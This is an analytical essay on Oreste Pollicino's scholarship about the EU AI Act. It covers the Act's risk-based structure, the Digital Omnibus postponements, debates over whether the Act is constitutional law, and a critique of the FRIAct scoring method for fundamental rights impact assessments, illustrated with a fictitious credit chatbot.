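# Oreste Pollicino on the EU AI Act and fundamental rights

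## The AI Act and Pollicino's writing on it

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and gives companies and public bodies stricter duties the more harm a use of AI could do. Oreste Pollicino, an Italian constitutional lawyer, sees the Act as both market regulation and part of a longer European effort to bring private digital power under constitutional values. How far that reading holds depends on what the Act contains and which parts already apply.

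Pollicino holds a chair in constitutional law and AI regulation at Bocconi University in Milan. His 2021 book, *Judicial Protection of Fundamental Rights on the Internet*, is about the role of courts in protecting rights online. A 2023 article in the *European Law Journal* described a move towards a "procedural" digital constitutionalism, and a 2024 book with Pietro Dunn is about AI and democracy. According to Bocconi University's profile *Oreste Pollicino*, he represented Italy at the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights from 2020 to 2025 and sat on its executive board, acted as the Commission's "honest broker" in the drafting of the 2022 code of practice on disinformation, and joined the plenary that discussed the first code of practice for general-purpose AI. Bocconi University also announced that he coordinates a committee that aims to support the Act's implementation in Italy, and MediaLaws'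 profile *Oreste Pollicino* lists him as an adviser to the National Cybersecurity Agency. These roles give him first-hand knowledge of the institutions he writes about, but they also mean that when he assessed the influence of the Agency for Fundamental Rights in 2026, he had recently served on its board.

### What the Act requires, and of whom

The European Commission's *AI Act* page shows the law as a pyramid with four levels of risk. The top level contains the nine practices that Article 5 prohibits, including social scoring, scraping the internet for faces to fill recognition databases, and predicting whether an individual will commit a crime. For example, employers may not use camera software to read employees' moods at work, except for medical or safety reasons.

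High-risk systems, one level down, are lawful but carry the heaviest duties. A system can fall into this category in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as hiring, exam scoring, credit scoring and policing, so software that sorts job applicants' CVs is high-risk because of what it is for. Annex I lists existing product-safety laws, and an AI component that performs a safety function in a product under those laws can also be high-risk. The Commission's example is AI in robot-assisted surgery. Before a high-risk system reaches the market, its developer must manage its risks, check its training data, document how it works, design it so that a person can oversee it, and put it through a conformity assessment.

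Article 6(3) exempts a system that falls within a use listed in Annex III if the developer itself concludes that the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or rights. The developer must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment.

The third level covers transparency duties under Article 50. An energy company's chatbot must tell customers that they are writing to a machine, and developers of image, audio, video and text generators must mark the output as artificial. All other systems, such as spam filters, fall in the lowest level, where the Act adds almost no duties.

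General-purpose AI models do not fit the Act's risk pyramid because they have too many uses to be ranked by use. The Act therefore covers these models, including the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, in a separate chapter. The duties in that chapter attach to the model itself and are stricter for the few models capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

Most of these duties fall on either the provider, which develops a system or model and puts it on the market, or the deployer, which uses a system in its own work. A firm that sells CV-sorting software is a provider, and a supermarket chain that screens applicants with it is a deployer. Article 2 covers providers in third countries as soon as they place a system on the EU market, in the consolidated text that Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces.

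The newest of the nine bans covers AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, and it applies differently to providers and deployers. A provider breaks it by selling a system intended to make such material, or by selling a general image generator that foreseeably and reproducibly makes it and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for that purpose. An advertising agency that makes ordinary pictures with a badly protected generator does not break the ban, although the generator's provider may.

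The job applicant is neither a provider nor a deployer. The Act protects applicants mainly by imposing duties on others, and much of the later argument about remedies starts from this point.

### The Charter and the internal market

The fundamental rights the Act refers to are those in the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union, which has been binding since 2009. The Charter's first fifty articles set out rights including human dignity (Article 1), private life (Article 7), data protection (Article 8), non-discrimination (Article 21) and an effective remedy before a court (Article 47). By its own terms, the Charter binds the EU's institutions, and the member states when they implement EU law. Under Article 52, a law may limit most of these rights if it leaves their essence intact and is proportionate to a legitimate aim.

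Recital 14 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the ban on sexual images, is a short example of that test. (A recital is one of the numbered reasons at the head of an EU law.) The legislators accept that the ban interferes with freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business (Articles 11 and 16). They weigh these freedoms against the dignity, integrity, privacy and equality of the people depicted and the rights of children. They then argue that the ban is proportionate because it covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, exempts material made with consent, and requires only reasonable safeguards from makers of general tools. A constitutional court would reason in much the same way, though this reasoning appears in the preamble to a technical amendment.

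The EU, however, has no general competence to legislate on fundamental rights, so it based the Act chiefly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows it to harmonise national laws so that the internal market works. Article 16 of the Treaty, on data protection, is the legal basis for some of the rules on biometrics. The first recital of the 2026 regulation also puts the internal market first. It describes the Act's aims as improving the internal market and promoting the uptake of trustworthy AI, while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights.

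The choice of legal basis shaped the AI Act's contents. The Act uses technical standards, conformity assessments and market surveillance authorities, which are the ordinary tools of EU product law for toys, lifts and medical devices. Pollicino's constitutional reading has to account for the EU protecting rights with instruments it first built for goods.

### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

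The Act was always going to apply in stages. Under the original plan, as described in the European Commission's (2025) amending proposal, most high-risk rules would begin on 2 August 2026 and the rest a year later. The Commission made that proposal on 19 November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The part on AI became Regulation 2026/1744, which Parliament and Council adopted on 8 July 2026. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun.

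| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban; marking of artificial content by generators already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
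| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in the products of Annex I |

As of early December 2026, all nine bans apply, as do the duties on transparency and on new general-purpose models. The ninth ban took effect on the day the four-month grace period for marking ended, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. The high-risk rules, the part of the Act most concerned with people's jobs, loans and schooling, do not apply yet.

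The postponement covers Article 27, which requires certain deployers to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. Recital 40 of the European Union's regulation postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III together, and Article 27 is the last article of Section 3. Tuffarelli and La Porta (2026) describe these sections as the rules on classification, requirements for systems and the obligations of operators. Because Article 27 concerns only systems listed in Annex III, it applies from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned.

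The Act exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before the rules begin to apply, as long as their design does not change significantly. Recital 39 now clarifies that the exemption covers a whole type and model, so a provider that has lawfully sold one unit before the date can keep selling identical units with no new obligations. The 2024 text grants the exemption to "operators", a term that includes deployers, so a bank that buys an old model of credit-scoring software in 2028 could fall outside Article 27. Under the same text, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Each month of postponement adds to the number of exempt systems.

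The legislators point to real practical obstacles. Standards bodies were late with the technical standards that providers would use to show compliance, and many member states were late in setting up their supervisory authorities. The legislators also promise in the recitals that the changes do not reduce the level of protection, which is harder to accept without qualification. The duties remain almost intact on paper, but if a scoring system rejects someone's loan application in the spring of 2027, there will be no Article 27 assessment behind the decision. Under the original timetable, there would have been one. Data protection law still applies in the meantime.

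Apart from the dates, the regulation adds some protections and weakens others. The ninth ban adds protection, as does a wider permission to process sensitive data, under strict conditions, to find and correct bias. But companies no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff and need only take measures to support it. The regulation also narrows the definition of a safety component and moves machinery out of the Act's main regime into the sectoral law on machinery.

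### Pollicino on the Digital Omnibus

Pollicino responded to the package within a week, in a column for the financial daily *Milano Finanza*. The CV *Oreste Pollicino*, from the university's business school, SDA Bocconi, dates the column to 25 November 2025 and lists its headline, which translates as "The EU heads for the Digital Omnibus: between simplification and loss of method". Palascino (2026) cites in a footnote a second 2025 article, which Pollicino wrote with the legal scholar Federica Paolucci for the online magazine *Agenda Digitale*. Its title is blunter: with the Digital Omnibus, Europe "may lose itself".

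Headlines are weak evidence because editors often write them, but these two agree with each other and with earlier ones. In May 2024, as the Act was nearing final adoption, Pollicino's column in *Il Sole 24 Ore* referred to a bitter taste and a challenge that the EU had only partly taken up. The February 2025 headline was that Europe had made its digital rules and now needed to apply them. On 30 October 2025, three weeks before the Commission proposed the delay, he and Paolucci explained the fundamental rights impact assessment to banks, insurers and public services in the same newspaper. Bocconi University's announcement of the Italian committee similarly quotes him as saying that the Act will work only if its standards "do not remain a dead letter".

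Pollicino's one specific criticism on record concerns proposed changes to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which Regulation 2026/1744 does not amend. In Promos Italia's *AI Act, GDPR and the Digital Omnibus*, an article of 22 July 2026, the lawyer Marco Tupponi reports that Pollicino described the proposed new definition of personal data as a genetic mutation of the European model. Whether information counts as personal would depend on whether the company holding it could reasonably identify the person. Protection would then vary with the means of whoever holds the data, whereas until now it has been objective and the same for all. This criticism does not address the sixteen-month delay. His known position is a general one. He opposes the way the Commission went about simplification and favours applying the existing rules. That position is in tension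 with a postponement, though someone who holds it could still accept that duties without standards or supervisors would have been a dead letter.

### Four texts

Pollicino's longer writing on the Act consists of four publications, two from 2025 and two from 2026. He wrote two of them alone.

Pollicino's most practical work on the AI Act is *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights* (2025), written with Cosentini, De Gregorio and seven others. It proposes a method called FRIAct for carrying out the Article 27 assessment. The method combines a questionnaire with a scoring matrix and gives each Charter right a risk score. The paper tries it out on a credit-scoring system named LoanLens.

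In *Possiamo affermare che l’AI Act sia parte integrante del digital constitutionalism?*, a three-page essay in the *BioLaw Journal*, Pollicino (2025) argues that the Act is an integral part of digital constitutionalism, the view that constitutional values and rights should limit public and private power exercised through digital technology. He has a serious reservation, however, about remedies.

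In *The Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA) and the EU's Digital Regulation*, Pollicino and Monti (2026) ask how far the Agency's reports and opinions have shaped EU rules on online speech and on AI. The Agency can advise the EU's lawmakers but cannot enforce rights or hear complaints. According to the authorship note, Matteo Monti wrote section 2, on freedom of expression, Pollicino wrote section 3, on AI and the rule of law, and they drafted the introduction and conclusions together.

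*Artificial Intelligence and the Rule of Law* (Pollicino, 2026), the last and broadest of these texts, starts from the AI-written summaries that now appear above the links on search pages. A reader who stops at the summary never reaches the sources below it, so a private system has in effect decided what that reader will treat as relevant. Pollicino argues that people can challenge power only if they can find out what it does and on what grounds, and he worries that opaque systems increasingly control both. He concludes that legality, equality before the law and access to justice must be built into how the systems work, with reasons that a court can review and human overseers who can intervene.

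## Is the AI Act a constitutional law for technology?

In the *BioLaw Journal* essay, Pollicino gives a qualified yes. He considers the AI Act part of digital constitutionalism, but not yet a constitution for AI. Much of the argument is historical, since he thinks the Act's constitutional meaning can be understood only in light of the previous twenty-five years of EU internet law.

### Three phases of EU internet law

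In the late 1990s and early 2000s, the EU regulated the internet lightly. The e-Commerce Directive of 2000 gave online intermediaries broad exemptions from liability for what their users posted, so that services could move freely across borders. Pollicino considers this sensible for the technology of the time. This approach became inadequate once algorithms and a few large platforms turned into centres of private power.

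Lawmakers were slow to react, so the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, acted in their place. In *Google Spain* (2014), a man wanted Google to stop linking his name to old newspaper notices about his debts. The Court held that a search engine must remove such links when the person's privacy outweighs the public's interest in finding them. In *Schrems I* (2015), it struck down the Commission decision that had let companies send Europeans' personal data to the United States under a scheme called Safe Harbour. These rulings strengthened privacy, but Pollicino calls the case law "creative and sometimes manipulative". It also left private companies to weigh rights against each other without the necessary procedural guarantees, as when Google decided which links to keep after *Google Spain*.

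The current phase began when the legislator became active again. The GDPR came in 2016, followed by the Digital Services Act (DSA) on online content, the Digital Markets Act (DMA) on the market power of the largest platforms, and the AI Act. In their introduction, Pollicino and Monti describe legislation as the means by which digital constitutionalism takes concrete form.

The events do not fit the phases neatly. The Court continued to intervene after 2016, striking down the successor to Safe Harbour in *Schrems II* (2020). *Schrems I* is also an awkward example of judges restraining private power, since the Court annulled an act of the Commission. Still, the outline is right, and it identifies the important question of who decides when rights conflict.

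A history of growing intervention shows only that the EU regulates more than it used to, so Pollicino needs a further reason to call the later laws constitutional. His "mosaic" of digital constitutionalism places the AI Act alongside DORA, the EU regulation on how banks and other financial firms keep their IT systems running. If DORA is constitutional, the label excludes very little. His case therefore depends on the features he finds in the AI Act itself.

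### Rights against private companies

Constitutional rights traditionally protect people against the state. Horizontal effect means a person can also rely on such a right against another private party. The Charter's text does not provide for this, but Pollicino and his nine co-authors recount in *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights* that the Court of Justice has accepted it for some rights. One of their examples is *Egenberger* (2018), in which a church organisation turned down a job applicant with no religious affiliation, and she could invoke the Charter's ban on discrimination in her case against it.

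American courts follow the state action doctrine, under which constitutional rights generally bind only the government. A social network that deletes a post does not violate the First Amendment, because it is not the state. Pollicino thinks this contrast with Europe makes the constitutional nature of the European project clearer. He sees the AI Act as part of that difference, since it brings private computing power under the control of common values.

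The contrast is real, but it supports less than Pollicino infers from it, because a law does not become constitutional law by applying to companies. Horizontal effect matters most where no statute already covers the dispute. The AI Act is a statute, and statutes bind companies in the United States too. The Civil Rights Act of 1964, for example, bars private employers from discriminating, although the constitutional guarantee of equal protection does not apply to them.

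Pollicino has since also qualified the European half of the comparison. In his section of the article with Monti, he notes that some Charter rights, such as the right to liberty and security (Article 6), do not have direct horizontal effect. He therefore finds the duty to assess effects on fundamental rights fairly clear for public authorities but more complex for private firms.

The remaining claim is that the AI Act continues the Court's work of applying rights to companies. The Court did this case by case and after the fact, whereas the Act sets general duties in advance, and an elected parliament voted for them. This answers Pollicino's complaint about the legitimacy of judge-made protection, provided the Act does not hand the weighing of rights back to companies.

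### Risk as a constitutional measure

Pollicino's boldest claim is that risk has become "the new constitutional metric". He contrasts a static catalogue of rights with a dynamic taxonomy of risks, and describes a move from a constitutionalism that balances values to one that manages risk. In his view, this move translates principles into tools that can adapt as technology changes, rather than abandoning them.

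The two methods can lead to different conclusions about the same error. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Suppose a hiring tool scores recorded interviews and wrongly rejects one deaf applicant in a hundred. A risk manager assesses how likely and how serious such errors are, and may find the remaining risk acceptable. A court hearing a rejected applicant's discrimination claim decides whether the employer can justify what happened to that person, and a low error rate is not in itself a defence.

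In his section of the 2026 article, Pollicino explains why a legislator concerned with rights would choose a risk-based approach. He argues that legislation on online speech could offer a model for balancing the rights at stake, but that AI affects too many rights for any statute to do the same. A credit score, for instance, may affect privacy and equality, while a border-control system may also affect the right to asylum. According to Pollicino, the Act therefore builds the balancing into its risk classes and impact assessments.

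This is a good argument against a single formula, but it does not show that risk classes were the only alternative. Pollicino compares the Act with the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which relies on general principles and on states' responsibility to protect rights. The EU could have written a law closer to that model.

The 2026 version of the argument also improves on the essay, in which balancing gave way to risk management. Balancing now takes place through risk management. *The European risk-based approaches* (De Gregorio and Dunn, 2022) takes a position close to this, calling risk a "proxy" for the search for a balance between individual rights and the internal market. It borrows the term "optimizing constitutionalism" for precautions that reduce danger without constraining businesses excessively. De Gregorio and Dunn have both written with Pollicino, so their agreement is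 not independent support.

De Gregorio and Dunn's main contribution is a scale that shows who does the balancing. The GDPR is at the bottom-up end because a company that processes personal data assesses the risks itself, chooses its safeguards and is responsible for the result. The DSA is a hybrid. It sorts online services into categories, but platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks of their own services and decide how to reduce them. De Gregorio and Dunn place the AI Act at the top-down end because it assigns the risk classes and leaves companies little discretion.

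De Gregorio and Dunn wrote about the Commission's proposal of April 2021, and the final Act leaves more to companies. Negotiators added the Article 6(3) exemption, which providers apply to themselves, and the impact assessment, which certain deployers carry out. The final Act is therefore closer to the DSA than they placed it on their scale. Every judgment left to a company revives the problem Pollicino saw in *Google Spain*.

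The taxonomy is also less dynamic than Pollicino suggests. De Gregorio and Dunn describe the risk categories as "set in stone within the law", with a procedure for amending Annex III. The Commission can update the uses listed under the annex's eight headings, such as employment or law enforcement, but adding a heading or a ban requires legislation by Parliament and Council, which added a ban in 2026. A harmful system may fit no category until the law changes. Pollicino acknowledged in 2026 that narrowly read risk categories can leave gaps in the protection of rights.

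Leufer and Hidvegi (2024), in *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*, criticize the risk-based approach as a whole. They argue that the EU has moved away from the rights-based approach of laws such as the GDPR, and that this undermines the Act's ability to protect human rights. Pollicino's texts suggest a reply. He treats the GDPR as an earlier stage of the same development, because it already required companies to evaluate risks and show that their safeguards were adequate. On this view, the EU had combined risk-based regulation with the protection of rights well before the AI Act.

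The reply answers the claim that rights and risk are simply opposed, but it also shows that the AI Act gives the people affected by a system far fewer rights of their own than the GDPR, which lets people see their data, correct them, have them erased and move them elsewhere. People keep their GDPR rights whenever a system processes their personal data, as hiring and credit-scoring tools do, so the loss is smaller than the objection implies. Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, defends risk-based regulation as the right approach to AI, but one can agree and still think that a risk-based law should give individuals more rights to invoke.

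Risks to rights are also hard to measure. Vargas and De Gregorio, in *The Transformation of European Risk Regulation* (2026), find that the EU increasingly assesses digital risks against constitutional values, where it once relied more on scientific evidence. This supports Pollicino's claim that risk has acquired a constitutional meaning. It also matters more who assesses the risk. Engineers can test how often a brake fails, but people disagree about how serious a loss of dignity is, so someone has to decide.

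### The product-safety objection

Pollicino's next two features concern how the Act regulates. The Act requires transparency, quality management, conformity assessments and periodic checks, and Pollicino links these procedures to due process, the tradition that power must follow fair rules. He thinks they avoid both a "fetishism" of new rights and a regime that relieves companies of responsibility. The Act also relies on co-regulation, in which companies build their own systems of assessment and correction and cooperate with the authorities. He writes that the state cannot regulate alone but does not abdicate its role.

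These are also the tools of product law, as Pollicino and his nine co-authors acknowledge in *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights*. They write that the Act follows a "product reliability approach" more than it serves as a fundamental rights instrument, citing its legal basis in the internal market. They add that it makes few concrete references to fundamental rights, and that its lack of individual rights and focus on providers and deployers reflect a market approach. They treat the impact assessment as a compromise between the product approach and the protection of fundamental rights.

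Pollicino thus published both descriptions in the same year. They are compatible if the essay is about the tradition the Act belongs to and the paper is about the tools the Act uses. But the essay also presents some of those tools as constitutional features, which is harder to reconcile with the paper.

Smuha and Yeung, in *The European Union's AI Act*, take the objection furthest. The provider of a high-risk system must identify the risks to fundamental rights and reduce them until the remaining risk is "acceptable". The provider decides what is acceptable, although the people who bear the risk might judge very differently. Except for certain biometric systems, providers of Annex III systems can also certify their own compliance, with no inspection or licence from a public authority before sale, whereas European regulators treat medicines much more strictly.

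Two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing technical standards for the Act. Once the EU has officially listed a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply, and anyone who disagrees must prove the breach. Smuha and Yeung expect these voluntary standards to become binding in practice, and they doubt that the drafting process is democratic or open. Kaminski (2026) describes the Act as a "legal exoskeleton", with hard law surrounding softer technical standards.

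Smuha and Yeung support their scepticism with a study of toys by Larson and Jordan. Over two years, safety recalls were 9 to 20 times more frequent in the EU, where manufacturers certify their own toys, than in the United States, which requires independent checks. This suggests that self-certification lets more unsafe toys through, though recall numbers also depend on how actively authorities search for faults. Self-certification may work even less well for AI, because a biased score is harder to notice than a loose part on a toy.

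Pollicino's best answer is that co-regulation keeps companies under public supervision. The authorities can demand a provider's documentation and, where necessary, its training data, and they can order a system off the market. But they mostly act after a problem has come to light. In the 2026 article, Pollicino reports, with evident approval, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' view that self-assessment works only alongside independent, well-funded and expert oversight. His defence of the Act therefore depends on whether the supervisors have enough money and expertise.

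Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, see the Act as a hybrid of product safety and fundamental rights. They do not object to product safety as such, but warn that the combination can fail if it ignores the structural differences between the two. In another version of their argument, they conclude that the Act risks delivering too little of both. The hiring tool shows how the two differ. A toy with a sharp edge is dangerous in every home, but the same hiring software may discriminate at one company and not at another, depending on who applies and how managers use the scores, so a check before sale can miss the problem.

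Pollicino can reply that the Act also applies after a system is sold. It places duties on deployers, some of whom must assess the system in the setting where they use it. This answers the objection in principle, but only for the deployers who must make that assessment. The product-safety label does not fit the whole Act either, since Kaminski points out that the later provisions on general-purpose AI depart from that framework.

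The bans in Article 5 of the AI Act work like constitutional prohibitions, because a provider cannot make a banned practice lawful by lowering the risk to an acceptable level. Pollicino grounds the bans in human dignity, the principle that a person must not become a mere object of algorithmic calculation. His examples are systems that manipulate behaviour and systems that use biometric data to sort people into sensitive categories.

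These bans are narrower than Pollicino suggests when he calls them an uncrossable limit on the logic of efficiency and profit. The ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and schools. Police may use live facial recognition in public places to look for victims, prevent a specific and imminent threat or find suspects in listed serious crimes, if a court or an independent authority approves. By 2026 Pollicino himself was writing that the exceptions in Article 5 raise questions about the protection of rights.

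### Aims, legal form and effects

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "constitutional", which can describe what the Act is for, what kind of law it is, or what it changes.

Pollicino's case is strongest on the Act's aims. The legislators set out to protect dignity, equality and other Charter rights from private as well as public power. They also wanted a single market for AI, and Smuha and Yeung argue that the Act puts that aim ahead of protecting people. De Gregorio and Dunn see no contradiction, because European constitutionalism itself seeks to balance economic freedoms with other rights. Their account of the EU is persuasive, since its Charter also protects the freedom to run a business. But by that standard, almost any EU law that regulates a market and mentions rights would count as constitutional law.

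Legally, the Act is an ordinary regulation. It ranks below the Charter, and the Court of Justice could annul it. Smuha and Yeung think its internal-market basis may expose it to a legal challenge, especially over AI in the public sector. Constitutions are also usually harder to amend than ordinary laws, whereas the Digital Omnibus amended the Act through another ordinary regulation. None of this refutes Pollicino, who says only that the Act could one day be remembered as a true constitution of AI if it strengthens remedies and connects with other legal systems.

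The AI Act's effects are still largely unknown. Pollicino judges it mainly by whether people can challenge automated decisions in court, and he finds it weak on this point. In 2026 he also questioned whether it restores rights or only produces compliance. For most of the uses that concern him, such as hiring, credit and public services, there can be no evidence of the Act's effects before the high-risk duties apply in December 2027.

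## The fundamental rights impact assessment and how to score it

Article 27 requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they first use a high-risk system. Pollicino's argument that the Act is more than product law depends partly on this assessment. FRIAct, the scoring method he developed with nine co-authors, can be used to check how well risk works as a measure of rights.

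### Who has to make the assessment

RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* reproduces the amended text of Article 27, which requires the deployer to describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, and which groups of people the system is likely to affect. The deployer must also set out the specific risks of harm to those people, the arrangements for human oversight, and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. It sends the results to the national market surveillance authority and updates the assessment when circumstances change. In similar cases, it may reuse an earlier assessment or one the provider has already made.

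*Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights*, which Pollicino co-wrote, gives police facial recognition as an example of a use that Article 27 covers. Suppose the police want to use it in an airport to find a wanted suspect. They would have to describe where and when the cameras run and whose faces they scan, which would include every passenger, among them children and asylum seekers. They would also have to consider how a false match could harm an innocent traveller, who might miss a flight or spend hours in custody, and say who checks a match before an officer acts on it. If the system works live in a public part of the airport, Article 5 allows the police to use it only if they have completed the assessment.

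Article 27 covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and any company that uses AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance. Examples of public services in the recitals are education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice. Systems that help run critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply, are exempt whoever uses them.

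Article 27 does not require a supermarket chain that screens job applications with AI to assess how the software affects applicants' rights, but it does require this of a city council that buys the same software. The chain must still follow the provider's instructions and have someone oversee the system, and the GDPR may require it to assess the risks of processing applicants' data. The provider also has its own duties. For applicants, the distinction between the council and the chain makes little sense, because a biased score can lose them the job in either case. The distinction also weakens Pollicino's possible reply to the product-safety objection. He and his co-authors suggest that deployers consider an assessment even for systems outside the high-risk class, but that would be voluntary.

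Where Article 27 does apply, it sets no limit on acceptable risk. The authority does not have to approve the assessment, and the deployer does not have to consult the people affected. A bank could identify a serious risk of wrongful refusals, describe its complaints procedure, notify the authority and go ahead. Article 27 would not stop it, though discrimination or data protection law might.

### A duty without a method

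The European Parliament added the FRIA to the draft Act in June 2023, two years after the Commission's proposal. The UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights had encouraged companies to assess their effects on human rights since 2011, and the GDPR already required a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for risky uses of personal data. Pollicino and his co-authors nevertheless think that lawmakers introduced the FRIA in haste and left its relationship to the rest of the Act unclear. They also give the duty's start date as August 2025, a year before it was originally due to apply.

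They mainly object that Article 27 lists the contents of an assessment without explaining how to make one. It also has no rule for balancing conflicting rights, which they find especially problematic because banks and insurers, not only public authorities, must make the assessments. For example, a bank might need data on applicants' ethnic origin to check whether its model discriminates, but collecting the data to promote equality would somewhat reduce applicants' privacy.

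Pollicino and his co-authors also point out that the deployer depends on the provider for much of the information. A bank that buys a scoring system knows its own customers, but it may know little about the training data or the conditions in which the system fails. They argue that the assessment can work only if the provider and deployer cooperate, although Article 27 does not require them to.

The overlap with the DPIA creates another difficulty. A bank that scores credit will often have to make both assessments, but the two laws define roles differently. The bank is the deployer under the AI Act and usually the "controller" under the GDPR, the party responsible for how personal data are used. If a provider keeps substantial control over its system, it may also count as a controller, which makes it less clear who must assess what.

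The Digital Omnibus solved part of this problem. The original wording, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, required the FRIA to "complement" a DPIA that already met some of the same obligations. Deployers may now copy the relevant parts of the DPIA into the FRIA or refer to them, so a bank need not describe the same system twice. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from the digital rights network EDRi, notes that the FRIA survived pressure to weaken or remove it, but warns that cross-references could become a shortcut that narrows the assessment to data protection.

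There are grounds for that worry. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, quotes the legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero's finding that other rights get limited attention in DPIAs in practice, although the GDPR already calls for a wider assessment. A bank can process an applicant's data securely and lawfully and still use a model that rejects too many people with disabilities. Combining the two assessments but keeping their questions separate is one way to avoid duplication while still covering those other rights. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en xarxa, a Catalan network of data protection officers, is a single document with separate questions about whether each assessment is necessary.

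The Act tasks the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose AI, with writing an official template. As of early December 2026, only a draft exists. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, published on 16 November, the public can comment until 15 January 2027, and the AI Office is looking for deployers to test the draft on their own systems. The draft turns the items in Article 27 into questions, and an explanatory notice covers who must make the assessment and when.

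Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it. FRIAct therefore cannot replace the official form, but a bank could still use FRIAct to work out its answer to the question about risks.

### How FRIAct produces a score

FRIAct starts with a questionnaire. The opening questions, about the system's purpose and the people it affects, are not scored. The multiple-choice questions that follow cover topics such as data, transparency, human oversight and monitoring. Each answer has a risk level between 1 and 10, or a range the assessor picks from. For example, if a person decides and the system only adds information, the assessor enters 1 or 2. If the decision relies on the system but a person can override it, the range is 5 to 10.

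If no one can override the system's decisions, explain or verify its outputs, or correct unfair behaviour, the assessment stops until the developer changes the system. Otherwise, the assessor averages the answers in each section and then averages the sections. The result is the Questionnaire Risk Indicator (QRI), also from 1 to 10.

The assessor then decides which of the Charter's fifty rights the system might affect. A guide explains each right and suggests questions. For the right to an effective remedy, it asks whether the system gives clear reasons and whether people can contest the output. Each affected right gets its own marks, again out of 10:

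- **Intensity** is the gravity of the worst harm that could result.
- **Effort of remediation** is how hard it would be to put the harm right.
- **Likelihood** is the chance of an error that harms the right.
- **Robustness** is 10 minus the system's accuracy out of 10, so 80% accuracy gives a mark of 2. Despite the name, a higher mark is worse. The assessor uses it only after deployment.

The marks go into four formulas:

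- Severity = (intensity + effort of remediation) / 2
- Probability = (likelihood + robustness) / 2, or likelihood alone before deployment
- Impact = severity × probability
- Score = 0.3 × QRI (as a percentage) + 0.7 × impact

A system passes if the score for each right is below 50. If any score is from 50 up to 75, the deployer must reduce the risk and repeat the assessment. If any score is 75 or more, the system cannot go ahead as planned. After deployment, the deployer should reassess the system at least every 12 to 18 months.

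Pollicino and his co-authors give impact the larger weight because it is specific to each right, but they call the weights "of course arbitrary" and say the same of the thresholds. They offer both as a starting point for further work.

### The LoanLens example

The co-authors try the method on a fictitious bank that already has a machine-learning model to calculate credit scores from customers' financial records. The bank wants to add LoanLens, a chatbot built on another company's generative model. The chatbot shows a loan officer the applicant's score, searches the documents and answers questions. The officer makes the final decision and can depart from the score if they give reasons.

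The questionnaire gives the system a QRI of 3.1, or 31%. For human dignity, the co-authors set intensity at the maximum of 10 because they regard a wrongful refusal as a severe violation of the applicant's dignity. They set effort of remediation at 2 and likelihood at 1, both because a human makes the decision. After deployment, they add a robustness mark of 2, and the QRI rises to 4.1.

| Human dignity | Before deployment | After deployment |
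|---|---|---|
| Severity | (10 + 2) / 2 = 6 | 6 |
| Probability | 1 | (1 + 2) / 2 = 1.5 |
| Impact | 6 × 1 = 6 | 6 × 1.5 = 9 |
| QRI | 31% | 41% |
| Score | 9.3 + 4.2 = 13.5 | 12.3 + 6.3 = 18.6 |

LoanLens passes easily, and no other right scores higher than dignity. Before deployment, 9.3 of the 13.5 points come from the questionnaire and are the same for every right. The other part of the score was meant to count for more but contributes less than a third of the points.

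### Why LoanLens could hardly fail

With likelihood at 1 and a QRI of 31%, no right can score above 16.3, even if the harm is catastrophic and almost impossible to repair. The result depends on the assumption that harmful errors will be rare. But the model needs to be only 80% accurate before the bank can use it, so it could get two hundred applications in a thousand wrong. Some of those errors would favour the applicant, but loan officers would have to catch nearly all the wrongful refusals to justify a likelihood of 1.

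The co-authors give no evidence that the officers would do so. Article 14 of the Act warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system suggests. An officer who must give reasons only when disagreeing with the score also has an incentive to agree. Human oversight lowers the result three times, through the questionnaire, the effort of remediation and the likelihood. If the officers are less careful than expected, all three marks are too low.

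Another weakness is that the co-authors base the mark for effort of remediation partly on how easily an officer can override a decision, although they define it as how hard it is to reverse the harm. A bank can easily approve a loan a month late, but by then the applicant may have lost the house.

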